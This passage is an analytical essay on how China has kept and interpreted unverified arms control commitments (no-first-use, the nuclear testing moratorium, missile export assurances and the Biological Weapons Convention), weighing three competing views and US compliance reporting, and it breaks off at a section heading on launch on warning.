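# China's record of observing and interpreting unverified arms control declarations

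## China's four commitments and the lack of inspection behind each

China has made four unverified declarations, which are arms control commitments that no inspector has a right to check. Such a declaration can be a policy statement, an assurance to another government or a treaty duty. In 1964 China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no-first-use. In 1984 it joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons. In 1994 and again in 2000 it gave assurances about missile exports, mainly to satisfy the United States, and in July 1996 it halted its nuclear test explosions.

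If Beijing and Washington jointly promised not to use artificial intelligence to develop biological weapons, nobody could check, because the work would run on ordinary computers and in ordinary laboratories. Using China's past conduct to predict how it would treat such a promise first requires knowing what it promised in the four earlier cases and in what legal form, because the four differ a good deal.

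### The legal forms

China's no-first-use pledge is a unilateral policy statement. The government made it on 16 October 1964 in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), which announced the country's first nuclear test. The statement also proposed a world summit at which the nuclear powers would undertake not to use nuclear weapons, but China's own pledge did not depend on the outcome. China also announced its testing moratorium unilaterally. In *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Ambassador Qin (1996) sent the United Nations a government statement announcing a successful test that day and a moratorium from the next. The text gives no end date for the moratorium and does not define "nuclear testing".

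A government can reinterpret or withdraw a unilateral promise without other states' agreement. Lawyers recognise an exception when the government intended the promise to be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held on this basis that France was bound by its public statements about ending atmospheric tests. China does not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so a ruling on its own declarations is unlikely. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2310 (2016)* praises national test moratoria but stresses that they lack "the same permanent and legally binding effect" as a test ban treaty in force.

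China's missile assurances refer to rules it did not help write. A group of supplier states set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrain the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The regime is not a treaty, and Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress, described it as voluntary guidelines with no legal authority. It consists of the Guidelines, a common export policy, and the Annex, a common list of items to control. Its strictest rules cover missiles inherently capable of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and production facilities. Members apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports of these missiles but do not ban them. Components and materials fall in a less strict category. China applied to join in 2004, but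 the members, who decide by consensus, have not admitted it. China says it abides by the Guidelines anyway, according to NTI's *China*, a profile by a US non-profit that works on weapons threats.

China's 1994 assurance is politically binding, meaning that it is a promise between governments and not enforceable as law. Christopher, the US secretary of state, and Qian, the Chinese foreign minister, presented it in Washington just after signing it (*The U.S. and China*, 1994). The United States would lift sanctions it had imposed in 1993, after which China would not export ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR threshold.

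Both ministers called the result an agreement, and the title "joint statement" does not settle its status. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2023), a parallel English and Chinese text of the 1969 convention, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its name. A fact sheet of the same day, the U.S. State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), is better evidence. Washington had urged Beijing to negotiate a "binding missile agreement", and the department presented the joint statement as only a first step towards resolving the issue. It also noted that US law would still require sanctions if China made a prohibited export. The promise therefore had a penalty behind it, but Washington controlled that penalty and would base it on its own finding of what had happened.

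The assurance of 21 November 2000 is harder to classify because it was a unilateral policy statement in form but also half of a bargain. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson issued it in Beijing. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reported that in exchange the Clinton administration resumed processing licences for launches of US satellites on Chinese rockets and dropped sanctions over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reprints both governments' statements from that day. The Chinese spokesperson said China had "no intention to assist" other countries' missile programmes, while the State Department spokesperson, Richard Boucher, said the arrangement "commits China" not to do so.

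The BWC, opened for signature in 1972, is the only one of the four that is a treaty in force for China. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The treaty provides for no inspectors or inspection agency. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. The main substitute for inspection is a set of confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports on members' laboratories, defence research and past weapons programmes. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), China has filed these every year since 1988 and has "strictly observed" the convention.

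No BWC member, including the United States, is subject to biological inspections, so their absence in China is not a special exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have an inspectorate, and the ministry counts more than 726 inspections under it on Chinese soil up to July 2025. China therefore accepts intrusive checks in at least one field where a treaty requires them.

A joint statement on AI and biological weapons would most naturally be a politically binding promise between two governments, like the 1994 missile assurance, but on the subject of the BWC. The two governments already issued a joint statement on the BWC on 27 June 1998, which the Acronym Institute reprints. Because the convention bans developing biological weapons by any method, a pledge about AI would restate part of a legal duty that both states already have.

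### A signature without ratification

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 does not fit neatly into any of these forms. It bans nuclear explosions for both military and civilian purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China and the United States both signed it on 24 September 1996, eight weeks after China's moratorium began, but neither has ratified it. The treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not.

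Until the treaty enters into force, on-site inspections are unavailable. Its worldwide monitoring network already operates provisionally, and *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) rates the network as more effective than the negotiators expected. Without inspections, however, very small explosions could escape detection, and a suspicious tremor may remain impossible to explain. No such inspection is available to check the US allegation of a Chinese test in June 2020. China denies testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

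Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The article sets no time limit on this duty for a state that has signed but not ratified.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention does not appear to bind China or the United States as treaty law over the CTBT. The convention covers only treaties that a state concludes after the convention has entered into force for it. China acceded on 3 September 1997, according to the United Nations' list of parties to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, almost a year after it signed the CTBT. Its one reservation concerns Article 66, on settling disputes about whether a treaty is valid or has ended, and does not affect Article 18. The United States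 signed the convention on 24 April 1970. President Nixon asked the Senate for its consent in 1971, but the Senate has never given it. The papers for that request are in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971).

For both states, then, the duty rests on customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. The United States generally treats the convention as an authoritative restatement of customary law, according to a legal page of the US agency NOAA. Most international lawyers consider Article 18 part of customary law, though they disagree about how far it reaches.

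The two governments have partly settled the point themselves. In September 2016 China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly declared that a nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT", wording that closely follows Article 18. The Arms Control Association's *UNSC Reinforces Taboo Against Nuclear Testing* interprets the declaration as the five powers reaffirming a legal commitment. That seems the natural reading, since a government that thought itself free to test would have had little reason to join the declaration. President Trump's more recent threat to resume testing puts the American commitment in some doubt.

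China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty obliges it not to carry out nuclear explosions, but does not require it to accept inspections.

### The four commitments compared

The table sets out the wording of each commitment and what a breach would involve.

| Commitment | Date | Operative words | Legal form | What outsiders can observe | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
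| No first use of nuclear weapons | 16 October 1964 | "never at any time and under any circumstances be the first to use" them | Unilateral policy statement | Silos, submarines and exercises, but not war plans or orders | A Chinese nuclear strike in a war where nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon |
| Testing moratorium | 29 July 1996 | "will start a moratorium on nuclear testing effective from 30 July 1996" | Unilateral policy statement, with a signature on the CTBT from September 1996 | Seismic signals, radioactive traces and satellite images of the test site; very small explosions may go unnoticed | A nuclear explosion, with room for argument over how small an explosion counts |
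| Missile exports | 4 October 1994 and 21 November 2000 | 1994: "will not export ground-to-ground missiles featuring the primary parameters" of the MTCR. 2000: "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | 1994: politically binding bilateral assurance. 2000: unilateral statement in return for US sanctions waivers | Shipments, and factories and test flights in the buyer's country, mostly through secret intelligence | 1994: delivery of a complete missile above the threshold. 2000: any help, including parts and know-how |
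| Biological weapons | 1984, when China joined the BWC | "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" them | Treaty duty without inspection | China's yearly declarations, published research and the outside of buildings | Making or keeping agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, perhaps in a laboratory that also does legitimate work |

The promises differ most in when a breach would come to light. A nuclear first strike would be obvious to everyone, but the pledge against it would already have failed when it mattered. Until a war comes, outsiders can only study whether China's forces and doctrine fit the pledge, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry still states in almost the same English as in 1964. Testing is the easiest of the four to monitor from outside, provided the explosion is above a certain size. Biological work is the hardest,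 because it needs no launch site or test range and little of its equipment is specific to weapons.

### What it means to keep a promise

People who argue about China's record often confuse three questions, which can have different answers for the same act: whether China kept its commitments as it interprets them, whether it kept them as the other side interprets them, and whether outsiders could know.

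The central sentence of the 1994 missile statement covers ground-to-ground missiles, so a Chinese official could argue that shipping components for them does not break the promise. An American official could reply that the next sentence, in which both sides reaffirm the MTCR Guidelines, covers components too. Christopher and Qian described the document differently on the day they signed it. Christopher spoke of a "global and verifiable ban" that went beyond the MTCR's requirements, although the text contains no means of verification. Qian called the statement a reaffirmation of a commitment China made in March 1992.

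The American reading has not always been consistent either. Kan points out that a 1996 State Department fact sheet said China had committed itself to export controls consistent with both the Guidelines and the Annex, while a 2000 Senate committee report said the department had told Congress that China accepted only the Guidelines. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) explains that because no treaty defines compliance on missiles, it is hard to define by standards that China can accept politically. The competing readings had consequences in the case of the M-11, a Chinese short-range missile whose transfer to Pakistan became the main dispute over these assurances.

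China's and the United States' official interpretations are closer on testing. According to the Arms Control Association, all five nuclear powers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the CTBT to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. If so, even a very small Chinese nuclear explosion would break the commitment under both countries' interpretations, and the dispute is about what happened. The moratorium statement alone would leave more room for interpretation because it doesn't define what it covers.

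The absence of confirmed violations is stronger evidence that China complied when violations would be easier to detect. Thirty years without a confirmed large test is strong evidence that China has carried out no large tests, because the monitoring network would very probably have detected one. The absence of confirmed tiny explosions is weaker evidence, and the absence of confirmed violations in biological laboratories is weaker still. The BWC is also harder to verify because its ban depends partly on purpose. Someone who found a stock of a dangerous pathogen in a Chinese laboratory would still have to establish whether the quantity made sense for vaccine or defensive research.

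## Three views of how Beijing treats uninspected promises

Officials and scholars disagree about why China keeps or breaks promises that nobody can inspect. On the self-restraint view, China keeps the declarations it chooses to make because its leaders take stated intentions seriously. On the verification view, a state keeps an uninspected promise only until breaking it becomes useful. On the pressure view, China's conduct depends on how precisely the parties word a promise, what other states do to enforce it and how well Beijing controls its own exporters.

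### The self-restraint view

The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, is a full official statement of this view. It argues that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and describes no-first-use as a form of transparency. American officials usually use the word to mean disclosing how many weapons a state has, of what kind and where. The Chinese government argues that it has told the world what its weapons are for and has kept to the same policy since 1964. It also says it has "always honored" its testing moratorium. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary in July, praising its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

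Nancy Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, defended a version of this view in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). She argued that China has historically put more weight on general statements of intent, rules of behaviour and "self-control", whereas American governments have cared more about numerical limits and detailed verification. She traced the difference to two assumptions.

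One view concerns security. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University and a leading Chinese arms control expert, argues that Americans think in terms of "threats", meaning adversaries they must deter from attacking. He says Chinese officials think in terms of "challenges", meaning weaknesses they should reduce whether the danger starts at home or abroad. Falling behind in a technology is one such weakness. According to Gallagher, China therefore runs many of its military research projects partly to understand what the United States has already mastered. If so, China may research a weapons technology without planning to use it, although an outsider would struggle to tell whether it does.

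The other assumption is about power. American realists tend to rank military strength above everything else, whereas Chinese strategists combine military, economic and political strength into what they call comprehensive national power. A government that thinks this way loses something it values when others catch it breaking its word. Gallagher used this to explain why Chinese leaders care more about declared policy than about matching other arsenals.

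She also drew on a group of US and Chinese experts whom the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American non-profit, brought together to discuss transparency. They concluded that in Chinese culture obligations follow more from the general state of a relationship than from the details of a contract. Claims about national culture are hard to test, and even if this one is right, a promise that rests on a good relationship could weaken when the relationship turns hostile.

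A more concrete explanation for China's secrecy about numbers is that its deterrent depends on enough weapons surviving an American attack. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has promised not to fire first. A list of numbers and locations would help an attacker find those weapons and judge whether missile defences could stop any that survived. The United States would risk much less by publishing a similar list, because it has more weapons to spare. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, made this argument in a remark quoted in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022). He said that, given American missile defences and possible new US missiles in Asia, nobody could expect China to be "both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers".

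Chinese diplomats also worry that verification benefits some states more than others. During the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, they accepted that both a monitoring network and on-site inspections were needed. But they objected that a few countries, including the United States, could add findings from their own advanced intelligence services, while most states, including China, would depend on the international system. Gallagher notes that Americans have often sought transparency to gather intelligence. She also reports a consensus among Chinese experts that verification is an "integral part" of arms control treaties. China's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections is consistent with this, but it may refuse measures it would accept in a binding treaty if they are proposed as separate gestures of openness.

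One passage in the white paper is hard to reconcile with this case. China's State Council Information Office wants the countries with the largest arsenals to cut them "in a verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner", yet it says each state should decide on its own transparency. Beijing is asking Washington and Moscow for a kind of assurance that it does not offer itself. Its defenders can reply that transparency is more dangerous for the weaker side, but that argument weakens as China's arsenal grows. As recently as 2019, Gallagher was explaining why China had "not (yet)" begun a major nuclear build-up.

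The self-restraint view predicts that China will keep promises that it worded itself and that fit its military doctrine, even where nobody could detect a violation. It also predicts that China will keep refusing inspections outside a treaty and will respond best to mutual declarations. The white paper lists several such declarations with approval, though no inspector could check them. China and Russia promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic weapons at each other, and China and the United States made a similar promise about targeting in June 1998.

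However, Meier and Staack found that Beijing was sceptical of informal codes of conduct for new technologies and more comfortable with legally binding agreements between governments, provided that verification was not very intrusive.

### The verification view

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate in March 2026 that agreements must be verifiable and enforceable. He said that without those qualities, or the political will to act on breaches, "we are only pursuing the illusion of security" (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*).

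The argument starts with a government weighing the benefit of breaking an uninspected promise against the chance of exposure and the penalty that would follow. Without inspectors, exposure is less likely, and the penalty is smaller because the accuser may be unable to prove its case. A state that keeps the same promise gives up that benefit.

Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state under DiNanno, called the result an "intolerable disadvantage", borrowing the phrase from a former director of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), the transcript of a public event that February, he said that a test ban becomes "basically a fig leaf" if very small explosions can't be detected.

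The administration used Russia as its historical example. In 1991 and 1992, the American, Soviet and then Russian presidents announced parallel reductions in short-range nuclear weapons, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which were political promises without inspection. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, that the United States had kept its promises while Russia modernised and expanded its forces.

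The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* gives a more mixed account of the same episode. Russia appeared to have kept some warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate, but had fulfilled most of its pledges and greatly reduced its stock. The example therefore supports the weaker claim that a country may keep part of an uninspected promise and break it where its military wants an exception, and it concerns Russia rather than China.

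The administration's main evidence about China itself is an alleged concealed nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. Yeaw argued at the Hudson Institute that states do not take such risks without expecting a significant gain, but conceded that Washington does not know what China gains. This reasoning is circular if the test is in doubt, because Yeaw infers the gain from the test. He had some independent support from members of a US commission, who suggested in 2009 that low-yield tests might be helping Russia, and possibly China, to develop weapons for fighting a nuclear war.

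US officials also contrast China's professed restraint with the growth of its arsenal. In Dawn's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal*, Yeaw accuses China of expanding without constraint "despite its claims to the contrary". The build-up does not break China's no-first-use promise, which sets no limit on the size of its arsenal. It also does not clearly break China's promise to keep its forces at the minimum that national security requires, since Beijing decides what that minimum is. Because China can redefine that promise, it gives other states little protection, which is a better argument for the verification view than the accusation of hypocrisy.

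James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, warned in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that Beijing might enter talks on AI to slow the United States, a separate concern from cheating. In conventional arms talks, he wrote, China always took care to propose thresholds that covered US weapons but not Chinese ones. He gave no example, which makes the claim hard to check. Gallagher makes a related point more sympathetically, writing that China has long championed forms of arms control that have broad international support but that the United States finds unacceptable.

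If Lewis is right, China could have a perfect record without having restrained itself at all, because it would have promised only what required no sacrifice. A long run of kept promises is therefore weak evidence of whether China restrained itself or just drafted its promises carefully. Promises that came to require sacrifice after China made them are better evidence.

People who hold the verification view expect China to cheat when a breach brings a military benefit and leaves only ambiguous traces. They also expect it to readily sign promises that bind its rivals more than itself, so they want access instead of assurances. Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, asked the other nuclear powers for commitment "not just with words, but with action". By October the US administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according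 to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

### The pressure view

Two specialists on Chinese security policy, Bates Gill and Evan Medeiros, studied how Beijing made its arms control decisions in the 1990s. In their 2000 article, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, they found that the government changed course as foreign pressure rose and domestic institutions grew. Since 1992, China had joined three treaties that it had criticised for years, covering nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

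The pressure on China was clearest in the case of nuclear testing. The other four recognised nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium for several years. France broke it in September 1995 but stopped testing again after January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and some analysts thought that Beijing called off another test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about contamination from the test site. China's military scientists had deep reservations about a test ban, but the leadership decided to sign, largely for the sake of the country's international image. The government described its own moratorium as partly a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. Japan restored its grants in 1997.

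This account differs from the self-restraint view because it attributes the promise to pressure from other countries. It also differs from the verification view because that pressure came from aid, diplomatic isolation and reputation, without inspections in China.

Voluntary openness was easy for China to withdraw when political relations worsened, and Gill and Medeiros also describe two examples. China had reported its arms trade to a voluntary UN register every year since the register began, but filed nothing in 1998 or 1999. It was protesting the US practice of listing weapons sales to Taiwan, which Beijing does not regard as a state. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Beijing cut back port visits and other military exchanges.

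Institutions matter most for exports. A government can keep a promise not to test by ordering one small part of its armed forces to comply, but a promise about missile parts depends on many companies with their own reasons to sell. Officials need a legal list of controlled goods, a licensing office and the power to punish violators. Without these, a forbidden shipment might reflect a decision in Beijing, a company acting alone or officials who chose not to check. China was building such a system in the late 1990s, and its Foreign Ministry set up a department for arms control in 1997. On this view, forbidden shipments should fall as the controls improve, provided the leadership wants them to work.

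Someone who holds the pressure view would also expect the wording of a promise to matter. China would stop exporting the complete missiles named in the 1994 assurance, continue at least some of the exports it left out, and change its conduct again once the broader assurance of 2000 covered those too. A vague standard, like the one the Carnegie Endowment described for missiles, makes it easier for exporters to claim compliance and for accusers to allege violations.

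More recent evidence also shows that China's record varies by subject. Meier and Staack write that China has worked smoothly with chemical weapons inspectors but has helped shield Syria from the consequences of using such weapons. Beijing supports new talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention but has backed baseless Russian claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Meier and Staack attribute these inconsistencies to conflicts between China's aims, which include strengthening non-proliferation rules and maintaining ties to particular partners.

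The pressure view predicts better conduct where a text is specific, where China would lose something it wants by breaching it, and where Chinese officials can control the people doing the work. It predicts worse conduct when relations worsen or the reward disappears. But its best evidence dates from the 1990s, when Beijing wanted Japanese aid and a better image after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. China is much richer now, and outsiders have fewer such ways to press it. The view can also explain almost any outcome after the fact, so its supporters need to specify in advance which pressure should produce which change.

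### How Washington grades China's conduct

Much of the public case against China comes from an annual compliance report that US law requires the president to send to Congress. The edition for 2024, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), explains how officials compare the exact language of a state's commitment with what they know about its activities. They draw on secret intelligence, cooperative verification, open sources, diplomatic exchanges and anything the accused state has told them. The State Department writes the report in consultation with the defence and energy secretaries, and the director of national intelligence must concur. Some findings and concerns appear only in classified annexes.

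The department's terms depend on both the legal form of the commitment and how certain the government is.

| Term | Type of commitment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation or non-compliance | Legally binding | The US government has determined that the state broke its obligation |
| Non-adherence | Politically binding | The US government has determined that the state did not keep its promise |
| Compliance concern | Legally binding | The US government has reason to suspect a breach but has reached no determination, because the facts or the law remain uncertain |
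| Adherence concern | Politically binding | The same suspicion and uncertainty about a political promise |

A reader who doesn't know these rules could easily misjudge an accusation. "Non-adherence" differs from "violation" in the legal form of the promise, though it may sound milder. China could commit a "violation" of the Biological Weapons Convention, to which it is a party, but never of its missile assurances, however many missiles it shipped. A "concern" is weaker than either because the government has not reached a conclusion.

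The department has used the phrase "inconsistent with" about China but does not define it. In its 2020 edition, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that China "could have conducted activities" at its test site inconsistent with the moratorium. The phrase describes conduct that would not fit the commitment, but "cannot rule out" and "could have" show that Washington did not know whether such conduct had occurred.

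In 2020 the department referred to Chinese biological research with "potential" military applications, but it dropped the word "potential" in 2021. The Washington Times (2021) took the change as a sign of new intelligence. That is possible, but an editor might also have cut the word, and a reader without clearance cannot tell which happened.

The Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 edition for raising suspicions about Chinese testing without public evidence and for leaving the details to a classified annex. The federation also suspected the first Trump administration of using the document to justify leaving treaties. Intelligence agencies have a real reason for secrecy, since publishing a finding can reveal how they obtained it. But outsiders must then take the finding on trust, even though, on the verification view, they should not take China's promises on trust.

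In 2026 the administration disclosed somewhat more when Yeaw gave the time, location and strength of the seismic signal behind the accusation about June 2020 and urged foreign seismologists to examine it. When a journalist at the Hudson Institute asked whether the conclusion rested mainly on circumstantial evidence, he declined to add anything. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute published eleven days after the accusation, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it.

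Beijing objects to Washington assessing other countries' arms control records at all. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US' accusations against China in arms control report* (2023), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin accuses Washington of praising itself while "acting as a judge" of others, applying double standards, and abandoning treaties when they no longer suit it.

Washington replies that it assesses itself too. The U.S. State Department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations in 2024 and said it carefully reviews any "legitimate" concern another country formally raises. This only partly answers Wang, because Washington decides which concerns are legitimate. The Federation of American Scientists found omissions that support part of his complaint. The 2020 edition of the department's compliance report covered Iran's nuclear activities at length but left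 out the nuclear deal that the United States had abandoned and then violated. It also omitted a planned American sea-launched nuclear missile that would break a U.S. promise under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

American lapses do not show that China kept its own promises, however, and China admits no faults in its self-assessments either. Washington's accusations can be true even though it is not impartial. The compliance reports are most useful as a dated record of what Washington was willing to assert and how confidently, and they need support from other evidence before they can settle a case.

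### Where the views part

The disagreement over no-first-use is about what China would do if it were losing a conventional war. According to Gallagher, Chinese leaders have always believed they could defend the country against a conventional attack without using nuclear weapons first. On the verification view, that belief would matter little if China were actually being defeated. The pressure view offers less guidance, since threats of sanctions would hardly matter by then, but it gives a reason to watch for new exceptions in the wording of the pledge.

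All three views can explain the absence of large, easily detected nuclear tests, but they differ on explosions small enough to hide. Those who trust Chinese self-restraint expect none, while those who think uninspected promises fail expect China to conduct them if its weapons designers would learn enough. Those who stress outside pressure would expect the risk of such tests to rise if the United States resumed testing, because testing would then do China much less diplomatic harm.

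Missile exports are the best test of the pressure view because the wording of China's promises, the American penalties and China's own export laws all changed over time. If transfers declined after those changes, pressure probably worked. If sellers merely switched from complete missiles to parts and know-how that were harder to trace, the verification view would better explain the change. A decline that began before the penalties would support the self-restraint view.

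The disagreement over biological weapons is about how to interpret omissions from China's yearly declarations. Officials may be hiding a weapons programme, they may disclose as little as possible about any military subject, or the questions on the forms may be vague and nobody presses for better answers. Outsiders would see much the same gaps in each case. If the declarations became more detailed after other states asked specific questions, that would favour the third explanation, while evidence of work with no peaceful purpose would favour the first.

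## Whether no-first-use limits China's nuclear forces

China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first does not limit how many it builds, where it bases them or how fast it could fire them. It restricts one decision that a Chinese leader might face in a war. The promise may still shape the weapons indirectly, because a country that plans only to retaliate needs a different force from one that plans to strike first. For decades China's arsenal was small and slow to fire, which looked like evidence of good faith, but it is now growing quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, an estimate by analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 620 warheads, roughly three times what the US Department of Defense counted in 2020.

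### The wording since 1964

In its statement of 16 October 1964, the Chinese government pledged never "at any time and under any circumstances" to "be the first to use nuclear weapons". The pledge names no adversary or territory, does not define "use" and does not depend on what other states promise. The government also condemned American "nuclear blackmail" but did not promise to refrain from nuclear threats itself.

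Thirty years later, in January 1994, China tried to make the promise mutual by sending the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on no-first-use, but none of them took it up. The joint declaration that China and Russia made that September was narrower. The State Council Information Office's *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005) describes it as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first "against each other". China conceded nothing new, since it had already promised this to every country, whereas Russia had dropped its general no-first-use policy in 1993.

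China once omitted its no-first-use pledge from a defence white paper, in April 2013. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), a paper from the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, recounts the argument that followed. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Xi Jinping had also left the pledge out of a speech to the missile force in December 2012. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), replied that restating the pledge did not fit the white paper's new format. She added that the white paper still described the missile force's job as deterring nuclear attack and "carrying out nuclear counterattacks".

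The government later restored the full formula, which supports Yao. It appears in the 2019 defence white paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). Cheng infers that Beijing now knows how closely Americans read these documents, and that another omission would therefore probably be deliberate.

In July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry revived the 1994 idea as a formal initiative at a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This time it offered the nuclear states a choice between a treaty and a political statement.

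China's State Council Information Office repeated the pledge in its November 2025 white paper and wrote that China was modernising its forces to protect "overall global strategic stability". That is a wider purpose than deterring a nuclear attack on China, and Cheng notes that the language is fairly recent. The newest restatement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (April 2026), calls China the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to have made such a commitment.

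The official wording has acquired no exceptions in 62 years. Chinese officers, former diplomats and military textbook writers, however, have suggested several.

### What the words leave open

If American aircraft destroyed Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional bombs, a nuclear response would count as first use under the plain wording of China's pledge, because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon and the pledge holds "under any circumstances". But Kristensen and colleagues report, without giving names or dates, that Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China reserves the right to nuclear retaliation if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces.

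This could easily come up in a war over Taiwan. China's DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 km, enough to reach the American bases on Guam, and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. One brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both missions. American commanders would have strong reasons to destroy conventional DF-26s early, and might destroy nuclear ones too.

The most detailed Chinese discussion is in *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for the missile force. According to Cheng, it lists situations that might justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence". These include conventional attacks on nuclear or energy plants, major cities and political centres, as well as invasion and threats to the regime. The textbook recommends nuclear threats in those situations, and it also restates no-first-use.

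Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the passage may be a bluff to discourage conventional attack. But a threat to use nuclear weapons first works only if the enemy suspects that China's no-first-use pledge has conditions.

#### Taiwan and American forces

China's 1964 pledge rules out first use of nuclear weapons anywhere, so it covers Taiwan even though Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and not another state. In September 1999 Sun Yuxi, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China stood by no-first-use and would not use nuclear weapons against Taiwan.

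Whether the no-first-use pledge would protect American forces defending Taiwan is more contentious. In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that he thought China would "have to respond with nuclear weapons" if the United States aimed missiles and guided weapons at targets on Chinese territory. According to Lieggi's analysis of the episode, *Going Beyond the Stir*, Zhu also said that no-first-use had really applied only to states without nuclear weapons. On that reading, the pledge would not protect the United States.

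Zhu was a dean at the National Defence University with no part in war planning, and he later claimed that reporters had taken him out of context. Within about a week Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing had contradicted him. The Taipei Times (2005) reported Li's assurance that the policy "will not be changed in the future".

In September 2021, Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, proposed that China's unconditional no-first-use pledge "may not apply to the US" without a mutual agreement or a change in American conduct, the South China Morning Post reported in *China should 'fine-tune' nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*. A month later, the government published a position paper backing no-first-use, according to the newspaper's *China backs 'no first use' nuclear policy*.

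Both episodes show the government defending the declared policy against prominent critics at home, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do while losing a war. Lowsen quotes Yao insisting at a Washington panel that the policy "will not change, not only in the Taiwan scenario". The Pentagon disagreed in 2024, writing that Beijing "probably would consider nuclear first use" if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Kristensen and colleagues, who quote that judgement, say both China and the United States appear to keep the option of first use open.

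#### Launching on warning

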